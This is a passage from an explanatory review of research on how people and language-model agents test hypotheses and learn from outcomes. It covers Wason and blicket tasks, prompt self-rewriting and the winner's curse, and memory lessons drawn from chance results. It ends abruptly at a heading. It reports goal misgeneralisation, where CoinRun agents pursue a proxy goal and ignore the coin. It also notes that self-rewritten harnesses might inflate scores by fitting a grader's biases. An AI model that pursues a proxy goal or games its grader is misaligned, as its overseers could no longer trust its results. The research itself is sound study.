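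Six of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 found it eventually. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who were right first time had tried 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong.

Testing a set that fits the guess can sometimes prove the guess wrong. If the guess were "any increasing numbers" and the true rule were "going up by two", then 1, 2, 3 would fit the guess but get a no. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they mostly used broad rules for which fitting sets are uninformative. Similarly, another restart could disprove the idea that restarting always works, but not the idea that an upload needs a restart.

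Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the task for language models. Each model played 80 games. In each game, it saw three numbers and then alternated between guessing the rule and testing a new set, for up to 45 turns. A game counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers tested 11 configurations, including three models that were tested twice, once answering directly and once writing out their reasoning first. Success ranged from 6% for the smallest model answering directly to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every configuration preferred tests that fitted its guess, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.72.

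Configurations with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but the ratio is a poor measure of skill by itself. Qwen3-14B, answering directly, had a ratio of 0.72 and found 23% of the rules, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.66 and found 73%. Letting Qwen3-32B reason first raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A test that breaks the guess is useful only if the agent chooses an informative one and interprets the answer correctly.

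### Causes that work only together

Another task, the blicket detector, comes from research on children. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the learner has to work out which objects are blickets. Any single blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them to be on the machine at once. The upload service is an example of an AND rule, because it improved only when the program both renewed the token and restarted.

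Suppose the machine lights up when objects A and B are both on it. Under an OR rule, at least one of them would also work alone. If the learner tries each separately and neither works, the rule must require both. A learner who assumes an OR rule and skips these tests may conclude that A alone is enough.

Adults assume more readily than young children do that a single cause is enough to produce an effect. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) describes a 2014 study by Lucas and colleagues in which preschoolers inferred AND rules (the effect needs a combination of causes) from suitable evidence, while adults tended to default to OR rules (any one cause is enough). Those adults had only watched demonstrations. When adults could choose their own tests in a new version of the task, the results suggested that their earlier difficulty came from learning passively. Language models did not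 consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, and did worse on AND rules than the best human explorers.

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), 85 children explored such a machine, performing about 12 actions each whether it followed the AND rule or the OR rule. They took roughly 23 seconds to make it work under the AND rule and 12 seconds under the OR rule. The researchers didn't ask them which type of rule it followed, because children find such questions hard, so the experiment measures how children explore more than what they conclude.

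Early language models did badly even when they did not have to choose the tests. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested Google's LaMDA on descriptions of several children's experiments. LaMDA scored between 0.44 and 1.12 on the AND and OR versions of the blicket task, compared with 3.42 on the simplest question about which of two gears drives the other. In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues found that agents built on language models reliably identified OR rules but failed on AND rules, a bias that resembled adults' more than children's.

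This bias has since disappeared in at least one setting. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) report that agents using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the standard task every time under both rules. But the agents' instructions named the two possible types of rule, which removes part of the difficulty, so an agent that has to think of the AND rule for itself may still overlook it.

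### Teaching people to make comparisons

If people misjudge useless treatments because they ignore what happens without treatment, explaining control groups should help. Chow and colleagues tested two short lessons. One was a single page on how clinical trials compare treated with untreated patients. The other added three claims by fictitious drug companies, and participants judged the claims and then got feedback. Everyone then rated a useless drug on the scale from −100 to 100.

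In two online experiments, 503 people each decided whether to treat 40 patients, one at a time. The lessons lowered ratings by an average of 7 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 14). About half of that reduction was associated with treating fewer patients, and the rest could easily have been due to chance. Even after the lessons, people treated more than half of the patients.

The lessons made little difference when the researchers decided which patients got the drug. In that experiment, 382 students saw the results for 25 treated and 15 untreated patients, one at a time. The longer lesson may have helped students who saw 80% of patients recover, but the evidence was weak. The lessons' small effect fits the idea that they helped mainly by changing which information people collected.

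The lessons also helped when the information was easier to use. In a fourth experiment, 386 people decided once how many of the 40 patients to treat, then saw all the results on one screen. The short lesson lowered ratings by 8 points and the longer one by 11, although people in every group treated about half of the patients. Among people who saw 80% recover, those given the longer lesson still gave ratings 0.45 standard deviations above zero on average, compared with 0.66 for those given no lesson.

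More extensive teaching has not removed the illusion either. Chow and colleagues cite an interactive lesson that taught adolescents about control conditions and an experiment that first showed people how often the outcome occurred without treatment. Both only reduced the illusion. In their own experiments, the lesson was about drugs and came immediately before a task about a drug. They suspect the lesson's effect would be smaller after a delay, and they did not test whether it carries over to other topics.

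Telling people what to do may be simpler than explaining why. When Blanco and colleagues told volunteers to press on half of the trials, the volunteers pressed on 48% on average, which is nearly the best split for comparing pressing with not pressing. Their average rating was still 26, far above zero, so a balanced set of trials is not enough if people then give too much weight to the presses that happened to work.

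### Prompting and training models

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first tells the model to take a property of its last test and try the opposite, so that after three increasing numbers it might try three decreasing ones. The second gives the model two rules to find, one for sets that fit and one for sets that don't, and replaces yes and no with neutral names. This makes the sets that break the original rule worth exploring in their own right. Averaged over the configurations, the share of rules found was:

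| | Usual instructions | Try the opposite | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering (six) | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Answers directly (five) | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but that holds only for the configurations that reason first. When models answered directly, looking for two rules often lowered their performance. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 33% to 10%.

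The instruction to try the opposite also helped on a blicket task with four or eight objects. Five models that reasoned first improved from 52% to 62% on average, while four that answered directly stayed at about 44%. Among the models that reasoned first, Qwen3-32B rose from 57% to 86%, but two others gained only 2 points.

Training can make models less dependent on a prompt to try the opposite. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests that models had chosen when instructed to try the opposite, then gave the trained models the ordinary instructions. A small model trained on a larger one's tests found nearly three times as many rules as before. Models trained on their own tests also improved on the blicket task, which was not part of their training, though an instruction written for that task improved their results more.

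The researchers then gave the trained models difficult mathematics problems and let them try again up to five times after a wrong answer. The small model eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, up from 33% before the training, and 40% in another, up from 30%. The larger model's gains of 7 and 2 points could have been due to chance. These are encouraging signs that the habit transfers, but in each case the models received reliable outside feedback on whether their answers were right. The researchers have not yet tried the method on work such as debugging, where an agent may have to decide for itself whether a fix worked.

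### Building the testing into an agent

Developers can guide a model's testing with surrounding software, often called scaffolding, without changing the model itself. Alderete and colleagues, all affiliated with the company Amigo AI, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a written plan with four stages: try single objects, try combinations, review the evidence and verify the answer. A fuller version added monitors that used a smaller model to check for signs of gaps in the plan and could add a new stage.

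Since the standard blicket task was too easy, the researchers changed the rule partway through. The machine at first needed two particular objects, but after it had lit up three times, it silently switched to a different object that worked alone. Each version of the agent played 110 games:

| Agent | Right answers | Answered immediately after the third success |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffolding | 87.3% | 12 games |
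| Plan only | 77.3% | 24 games |
| Plan and monitors | 89.1% | 10 games |

The last column counts games that the agent was certain to lose because its third success changed the rule and it then answered without testing again, reporting a rule that was no longer true. The full scaffolding did clearly better than the plan alone, but it won only two more games than the agent without scaffolding, a difference well within chance.

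The scaffolding looked more useful when the new rule required three objects together. In one series, among games in which the agent kept testing after the change, the agent with full scaffolding was right in 100% and the plain agent in 80%. However, Alderete and colleagues had already seen earlier results when they decided to count only these games. One monitor also checked specifically whether a rule that had worked was now failing, and notified the agent that the rule seemed to have changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a specific hint helps than that the scaffolded agent can notice changes the designers did not foresee.

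The monitors gave no reliable benefit in two other variations, one where the order of the objects mattered and one where the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time. In the second, all three versions of the agent found the rule in 73% to 77% of games. The monitors included a check for randomness, but an agent that recognises a result is partly luck still needs repeated trials to tell a weak cause from something that has no effect. The full scaffolding also cost 30% to 50% more to run than the plain agent.

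## Overfitting to lucky scores and narrow conditions

Developers often try several versions of an agent's behaviour and keep the one that scores best. That version can do worse later for either of two reasons. Its score may have been lucky, in which case it will probably fall on another test of the same kind. Or the behaviour may work only because of some feature of the conditions in which the agent learned it, in which case it will keep passing tests of the same kind but fail when the conditions change.

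### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose the upload program can choose between restart scripts, and 70% of retries succeed whichever script it uses. If it tries two scripts once each and keeps the better one, the winner scores 100% unless both retries fail, which happens 9% of the time. The winner's score therefore averages 91%, which is 21 points too high. This overstatement is called the winner's curse. Each script's score is right on average, but the program introduces an error when it picks the higher score and treats it as that script's true success rate.

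For longer tests, we can write each script's score as its true success rate p plus an error with standard deviation σ. If K scripts are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score is p plus the largest of K errors. When the errors are roughly normal, this gives:

expected best score = p + σ × κ

Here κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. With two scripts, the larger error is the average of the two errors plus half the gap between them. The errors average zero, and the gap averages 2σ/√π, so κ is 1/√π, or 0.56. With more scripts, the chance that all K draws fall below some value is the chance that one does, raised to the power K. This gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its average, κ, is 1.03 for four scripts and 1.77 for 16.

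If the program tries each script on n uploads, σ is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 16 uploads this is 0.115, so the best of four scripts should score about 0.70 + 1.03 × 0.115 = 0.82. The normal distribution is only an approximation, and the exact figure is 81%. These are the average winning scores when every script really succeeds 70% of the time:

| Uploads per script | Best of 4 scripts | Best of 16 scripts |
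|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81% | 89% |
| 64 | 76% | 80% |
| 256 | 73% | 75% |

Quadrupling the number of uploads roughly halves the overstatement.

Usually some candidates really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true success rates and the errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations s and σ, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is s²/(s² + σ²). When s is 5 percentage points, that share is 16% with 16 uploads per script and 75% with 256.

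Keeping a change only if it beats the current version adds to the bias. Hu and Tang give the example of a single change that lowers true performance by one standard error of the test. It beats the current version 16% of the time, and when it does, its score is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a standard error.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

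Hu and Tang measured this effect in language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen2.5 model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The system kept the best version if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small set of test items, which was the same in every round. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The researchers also scored instructions on 600 items that were not used to choose them.

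Nearly all the useful rewriting came at the start. The models began with a one-sentence instruction, and on TREC at least 75% of the first rewrites improved it. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using stronger models to write the rewrites made little difference to these figures.

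Hu and Tang then ran a larger, preregistered study covering four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. With 16 test items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

On Banking77, the average reported gain in the runs with 16 items was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change well within chance. On TREC the models did improve, and the larger test produced larger gains. The smaller model gained 13.7 points with 16 items and 24.2 with 256. No version of the procedure gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K, so a more accurate test doesn't help much when few good changes are available.

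The same pattern appeared in a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, when it started from an instruction that was already good. In the four runs Hu and Tang had planned for each task, the reported gains for models with 16 test items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

GEPA, an existing tool that improves prompts by having a model reflect on its failures, also had inflated scores. With 16 items, the scores it uses internally to select prompts showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so Hu and Tang's finding does not cast doubt on them.

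A larger test did not help GEPA find better prompts, partly because it left less of the evaluation budget for trying new ones. With a 256-item test, GEPA had found only three candidates after 1,000 evaluations and had done about a tenth as much reflection as with a 16-item test. A small test can therefore be reasonable for finding improvements, even though it measures them poorly.

### Scoring the winner again

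The simplest correction is to score the winner again on fresh items. For example, a script with a true success rate of 70% might win by scoring 81% on 16 uploads, which may have been easy ones. Picking it as the winner doesn't bias its score on the next 64 uploads, so that score will average 70%.

To measure a gain, the developers should score both the starting version and the final version on the fresh items. The starting version may also have been lucky or unlucky on the original items, and comparing its old score with the final version's new one would include that error in the measured gain.

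Hu and Tang tried this with 64 fresh items. The two sets of answers took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 16-item run uses to test new versions. The re-scored gains were right on average, and the typical error (root mean square) fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still as large as many of the gains, so a single re-scored result can easily be wrong about whether a small improvement is real. Measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred fresh items.

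The correction also works only if the fresh score doesn't influence which version the developers keep. If they re-score ten versions and keep the one with the highest new score, the winner's curse returns.

### Stricter rules for adopting a change

Hu and Tang tried three rules that require stronger evidence before adopting a change, as a remedy for changes that win by luck. With 16 test items, none of the rules reliably beat greedy acceptance, which keeps whatever scores higher.

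- A paired significance test at the 5% level did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger one. With 16 items, a change can pass this test only with a measured gain of at least 31 points, for example by correcting five answers and spoiling none. The test therefore rejects many real improvements.
- Choosing the best version on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind on average, with a standard error of 1.2.
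- A Bayesian rule that used earlier runs to estimate how often changes help ended 2.1 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead.

Greedy acceptance may also be stricter than it looks when it reuses the same items. Suppose a script with a true success rate of 70% was accepted after scoring 81%. A new script with a true rate of 75% will usually score below 81% and be rejected, unless it benefits from the same luck. An early lucky winner therefore blocks harmful changes along with some useful ones. Hu and Tang found results consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the cause. Drawing new items every round would remove the effect, but when they tried it in one setting, with three runs, it did not raise the final gain.

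ZayxShawn reached a more favourable conclusion about strict rules, partly because the useful change was easy to detect. In one experiment, each agent started with an instruction that badly damaged its mathematics. Removing it was the one useful change, and it helped so much that a strict rule was unlikely to reject it. Greedy acceptance adopted about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of which did not help. ZayxShawn's sequential test and an ordinary paired test both adopted only the removal. With the larger of the two models, both tests gained 74 points on average, compared with 54 for greedy acceptance, whose results varied widely between runs.

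An average gain can also hide new failures. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, consider agents that change their harness, the prompts, tools and other software around a fixed language model. Such agents usually look for changes that fix their failures, which may spoil tasks they already do well. The researchers prove a lower limit on the overall gain:

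overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ

Z is the agent's current failure rate. L is how much improvement on failed tasks adds to the overall success rate, and δ is the largest average change allowed on tasks where the agent succeeded. The formula counts all of that change as a possible loss. If an agent fails 30% of the time and a modification fixes a fifth of those failures, L is 0.06. With an average change of at most 5 points on the other tasks, the overall gain is at least 0.06 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the limit were 10 points, the formula would no longer guarantee a gain.

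L has to come from a comparison between the old and new versions, since some failed tasks would succeed on a second try anyway.

Cai and colleagues turn the formula into a rule for adopting changes, adding an allowance for errors in estimating each quantity. Their mathematical guarantee depends on having suitable samples of the tasks users will bring. It also becomes harder to meet as an agent improves, because the remaining gains are smaller and take more evaluations to confirm.

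#### When held-out tasks are too similar

In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether improvements to a harness carry over to other kinds of work. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own harness using 120 legal tasks, then tested the rewritten harness on 40 new legal tasks and on three benchmarks of other professional work. Their method, RRSI, limits how many edits each new version can combine and rejects edits that mention details of particular tasks. It also removes parts of the harness that have stopped helping and allows extra computing only if the gain is large enough.

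| Harness | Legal tasks used for selection | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Rewritten without RRSI's limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Meta-Harness, an earlier method | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI had the smallest gain on the tasks used for selection and the largest gain on other work. Meta-Harness and RRSI scored the same on the new legal tasks, so this difference did not appear there. Testing on new tasks could correct for luck, but these were too similar to the original tasks to show which improvements depended on the kind of task.

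Some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade the work, so a harness might score higher by fitting the grader's biases. But RRSI also raised scores on an unfamiliar set of engineering tasks graded by simulators, so this probably doesn't explain all of its gains.

### Behaviour that fits only the training conditions

If restarts help the upload program only because the current version of the service leaks memory, they will keep helping with new uploads to that version. The agent can learn that the benefit depends on the leak only by testing restarts on a server without it.

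#### Memorised sequences

An extreme example comes from early research with the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that in almost all of these games, play originally began from the same state and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. A program could therefore get a high score by memorising a sequence, without reacting to the screen.

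To demonstrate this, researchers wrote a program called the Brute. It records the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for something better. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Repeating a sequence in the same game would give the same score every time, so its scores were not lucky in the sense of the winner's curse.

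The researchers then introduced sticky actions. At each step there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, would then run as planned only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen:

| Game | Brute, original game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original game | DQN, sticky actions |
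|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On the original versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute looked about twice as good as DQN. With sticky actions, it lost about 90% or more of its score in both games, while DQN's scores hardly changed.

Some kinds of variation are too weak to expose memorisation. Researchers tried starting each game with a random number of idle moves, but methods like the Brute still did well because everything after the start remained predictable. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turns on sticky actions by default.

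#### The coin at the end of the level

Varying the levels of a game makes memorisation harder. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the right. A computer generates the levels, so there are practically unlimited new ones for testing. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, for the same total time, and found these success rates:

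| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% |

Agents trained on few levels did best on those levels and worst on new ones. A larger network generalised better, reaching 97.8% on new levels after training on 16,000. Adding random actions during training also helped.

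But the coin was at the far right of every level, including the new ones. An agent that looked for the coin and one that just ran right would both succeed, so nobody could tell from the 90% score which of the two the training had produced.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with the coin at the end of the level, then tested it with the coin somewhere else. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

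The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to seek the wall rather than to run right. To test this, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time.

The part of the agent that predicts future rewards made its highest predictions just before the wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no clear difference to them. So two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

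Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. In those levels, an agent that ran right could miss the coin and earn nothing, so the reward depended on getting the coin rather than on reaching the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find it anywhere.

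That much variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a small area around the corner, the agents still used the corner as a guide, and stopped only when the area was quite large. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), which studies a similar maze, found that agents learned a location instead of the goal's appearance whatever the training method. One suggested reason is that a location may be easier to learn.

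Measuring this failure also requires a base rate, because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. Most of the trained agent's successes are therefore weak evidence that it was looking for the coin.

An agent with this habit may not be able to tell that anything has changed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved their results, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all, perhaps because the agents had never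 needed to track the coin to earn a reward. If so, they could not have noticed that the coin was in an unusual place.

### A wrong theory that won a level

A language model can make a similar mistake with an explanation it has put into words. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. In 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the games, examined 160 recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 playing them. The recordings include the models' written reasoning. Both models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

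ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Opus playing a game code-named ka59. Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions. It wrongly believed that clicking teleported the character it controlled, but the level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required the real rules, which involved matching shapes and pushing. Opus kept its mistaken idea of the click and developed it into a new rule, that it should click each target to fill it. It never recovered and scored 2.04% on the game.

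Winning the first level was poor evidence for the theory, because a player who understood the game would have won too. Telling the two explanations apart required an action for which they predicted different results, as moving the coin distinguished the two explanations of the CoinRun agent's success. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Opus treated its win as confirmation of the theory and never checked why its strategy had worked.

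The wrong theory may not be the only reason Opus failed. In another game, ar25, it cleared the first level with a correct understanding of how objects moved in mirror image. On the second level it discovered the new rule, that it could move the mirror's axis, but then formed false ideas about punching holes and did badly. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the important objects in ka59 but never settled on a plan. A correct first theory would have given Opus a better chance at the second level but would not have guaranteed success.

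The analysis also relied on AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, although people then checked the findings by hand. A model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what determined its actions. The ka59 case clearly illustrates the error, but the analysis does not show how often models make it.

Scores on the benchmark have since risen steeply. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, Astra scored up to 99.9%. In one set of runs with preserved reasoning, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

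A model could hardly score 99.9% if it often carried a wrong theory from one level to the next and never recovered, so language models can avoid this error in these games. In one game that Astra played with extra programming tools, it wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened, the kind of check Opus needed in ka59.

The scores don't measure how often Astra starts with a wrong theory, or how often it wins a level before correcting one. Opus's 37-action win on the first level of ka59 looked clean too, and people found the mistake only when they examined its reasoning. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't count such cases. The headline scores also come from a semi-private set of games, whereas ka59 is public.

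ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and no randomness. A player can therefore learn what a click does in a given situation by trying it once. When a retry succeeds 70% of the time whatever the program does, a single trial can't show whether a restart helped, so success in these games doesn't show that a model would test a restart properly.

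## Agents that store their successes in memory

Many agents built on language models learn without any change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They write notes about finished tasks and read them before later ones. For the upload program, the loop might go like this:

1. An upload fails. The model restarts the service and tries again, and the file goes through.
2. A test, a user or the model itself grades the run as a success.
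3. The model writes a lesson, "Restart the service before retrying a failed upload", and the software saves it.
4. When another upload fails, the software searches the memory for similar tasks and adds the lesson to the model's instructions.
5. The model follows the lesson and restarts the service, and this run goes into memory too.

A written lesson can take a model from rarely restarting to nearly always restarting in a single step, whereas one success under linear reward-inaction with α = 0.1 moved the probability of restarting only from 0.50 to 0.55. Under the assumptions used earlier for a run of ten successes, one success raises the probability that restarting helps from 50% to only 57%. The lesson can have the same wording after one success as after a hundred, so it gives a model that reads it later no indication of how little evidence there was.

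### How ReasoningBank works

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, developed largely at Google. Before each task, the software finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds their lessons to the model's instructions. After the task, the same model judges whether it succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. It then writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short piece of advice. The model is instructed to analyse why the run worked if it judged the run a success, or to reflect on the causes of failure and find ways to prevent them if it did not. The software simply adds the new lessons to the old ones.

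The lessons help on average. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, they raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and cut the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. On the shopping tasks, lessons from successes alone raised the rate from 39.0% to 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%.

The model judged only 72.7% of its shopping runs correctly. To test whether this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true results. The agent did about equally well whether 70% or 90% of the labels were right, which suggests that random grading errors do little harm. But a correct label can also mislead. The upload program's first restart came before a successful upload, so a perfect judge would have approved it.

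In an extended version, the model attempts the same task several times and compares the attempts before writing its lessons. With five attempts per shopping task, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. Comparing attempts can expose some coincidences, but it can't show whether restarting the service helps if the model restarts it every time.

### Lessons from a chance outcome

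People often judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described this outcome bias in 1988. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether something similar happens when language models write lessons using a slightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions. Nakayashiki ran the study in October 2026 and published the full plan before collecting the results.

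The study used 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log of 180 to 365 past runs of each tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. Each test had three stages:

1. In a scripted run, an agent used one of the tools. The study assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary error.
2. A model read the run and wrote a lesson from it.
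3. A new session of the same model saw the log, the result of the scripted run and one memory item, then chose a tool for the next run. The item was either the lesson or something else for comparison, such as an irrelevant fact.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in all. They chose the worse tool this often:

| Scripted run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
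| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The study's main measure is an interaction, which is how much more the outcome changed the choice with the lesson than with the irrelevant note. For the better tool, the interaction was (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 12.6). For the worse tool, it was (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 points (−0.1 to 0.5).

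If the tools succeed 86% and 60% of the time, a model that picks the worse tool 11.2 percentage points more often after the better one fails will have about three fewer successes per 100 of those runs. A model that stayed with the worse tool would also stop getting new results from the better one, as in the hot-stove effect.

The lesson had this effect only when combined with a reported failure. When models read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. A lesson stored after one failure might therefore have no effect until the next failure. The study did not test a memory item that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice.

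In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. This is sensible advice for finishing a task, but the new session applied it to the next day's first choice and picked a tool that had worked 196 times out of 365 over one that had worked 309 times. Claude Opus 5.5, writing about a different failure, called it "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool.

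The models behind this average differed widely. With the failure lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the tests that made up the main measure for the better tool. Each model read only its own lessons, so the study can't show whether the differences came from how well the models wrote the lessons or how carefully they read them.

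The interaction was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the rest. Without that statement, switching tools after a failure could be reasonable. With success rates of 88% and 60%, avoiding the better tool makes sense if there is more than a 32% chance that it has stopped working altogether (1 − 0.60/0.88). But models with the irrelevant note almost always kept the better tool after seeing the same log and failure, so the lesson changed decisions without adding any evidence about the tools.

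#### Why lucky successes did so little

Lucky successes caused almost none of the damage here, although Skinner's account of his pigeons would lead us to expect them to cause most of it. The log is probably part of the reason. A tool that works 60% of the time will often succeed, so one more success from it gives a model little reason to abandon a tool with a much better record. A failure of the better tool is at least a possible sign that something has changed.

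Nakayashiki suggests that the writing instructions also contribute. After a failure, the model has to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it, which presupposes that there was a mistake. The scripts also differ in that the agent using the better tool gave the tool's reliability as its reason, whereas the agent using the worse tool gave no reason, so there was no argument to include in a lesson from a lucky success.

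The study suggests that lucky successes do little harm when a model can see reliable success rates for both options, but it didn't test models without that information. The upload program has no record of plain retries, so a lesson recommending restarts wouldn't conflict with anything in its log.

The study also gave the models only one lesson at a time, which they read once, and had them name a tool without running it. A real agent may retrieve several lessons that reinforce or contradict each other. Nobody has yet repeated the study, and language models did most of the work on it, including the reviews.

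### Mistakes that accumulate

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store whole runs as examples. They found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, an effect they call experience-following. This is useful when the stored output was right, but otherwise the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and the new run may then be stored as another bad example.

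The researchers tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Their success rates depended on what they stored:

| Runs added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
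| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

For the first two agents, storing everything was clearly worse than keeping only the examples they started with. To measure the damage from stored mistakes, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but with correct outputs. The agent that stored everything and the one that relied on a language model's approval both fell further and further behind this corrected version, while the one with the strict check caught up.

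#### Inflated scores

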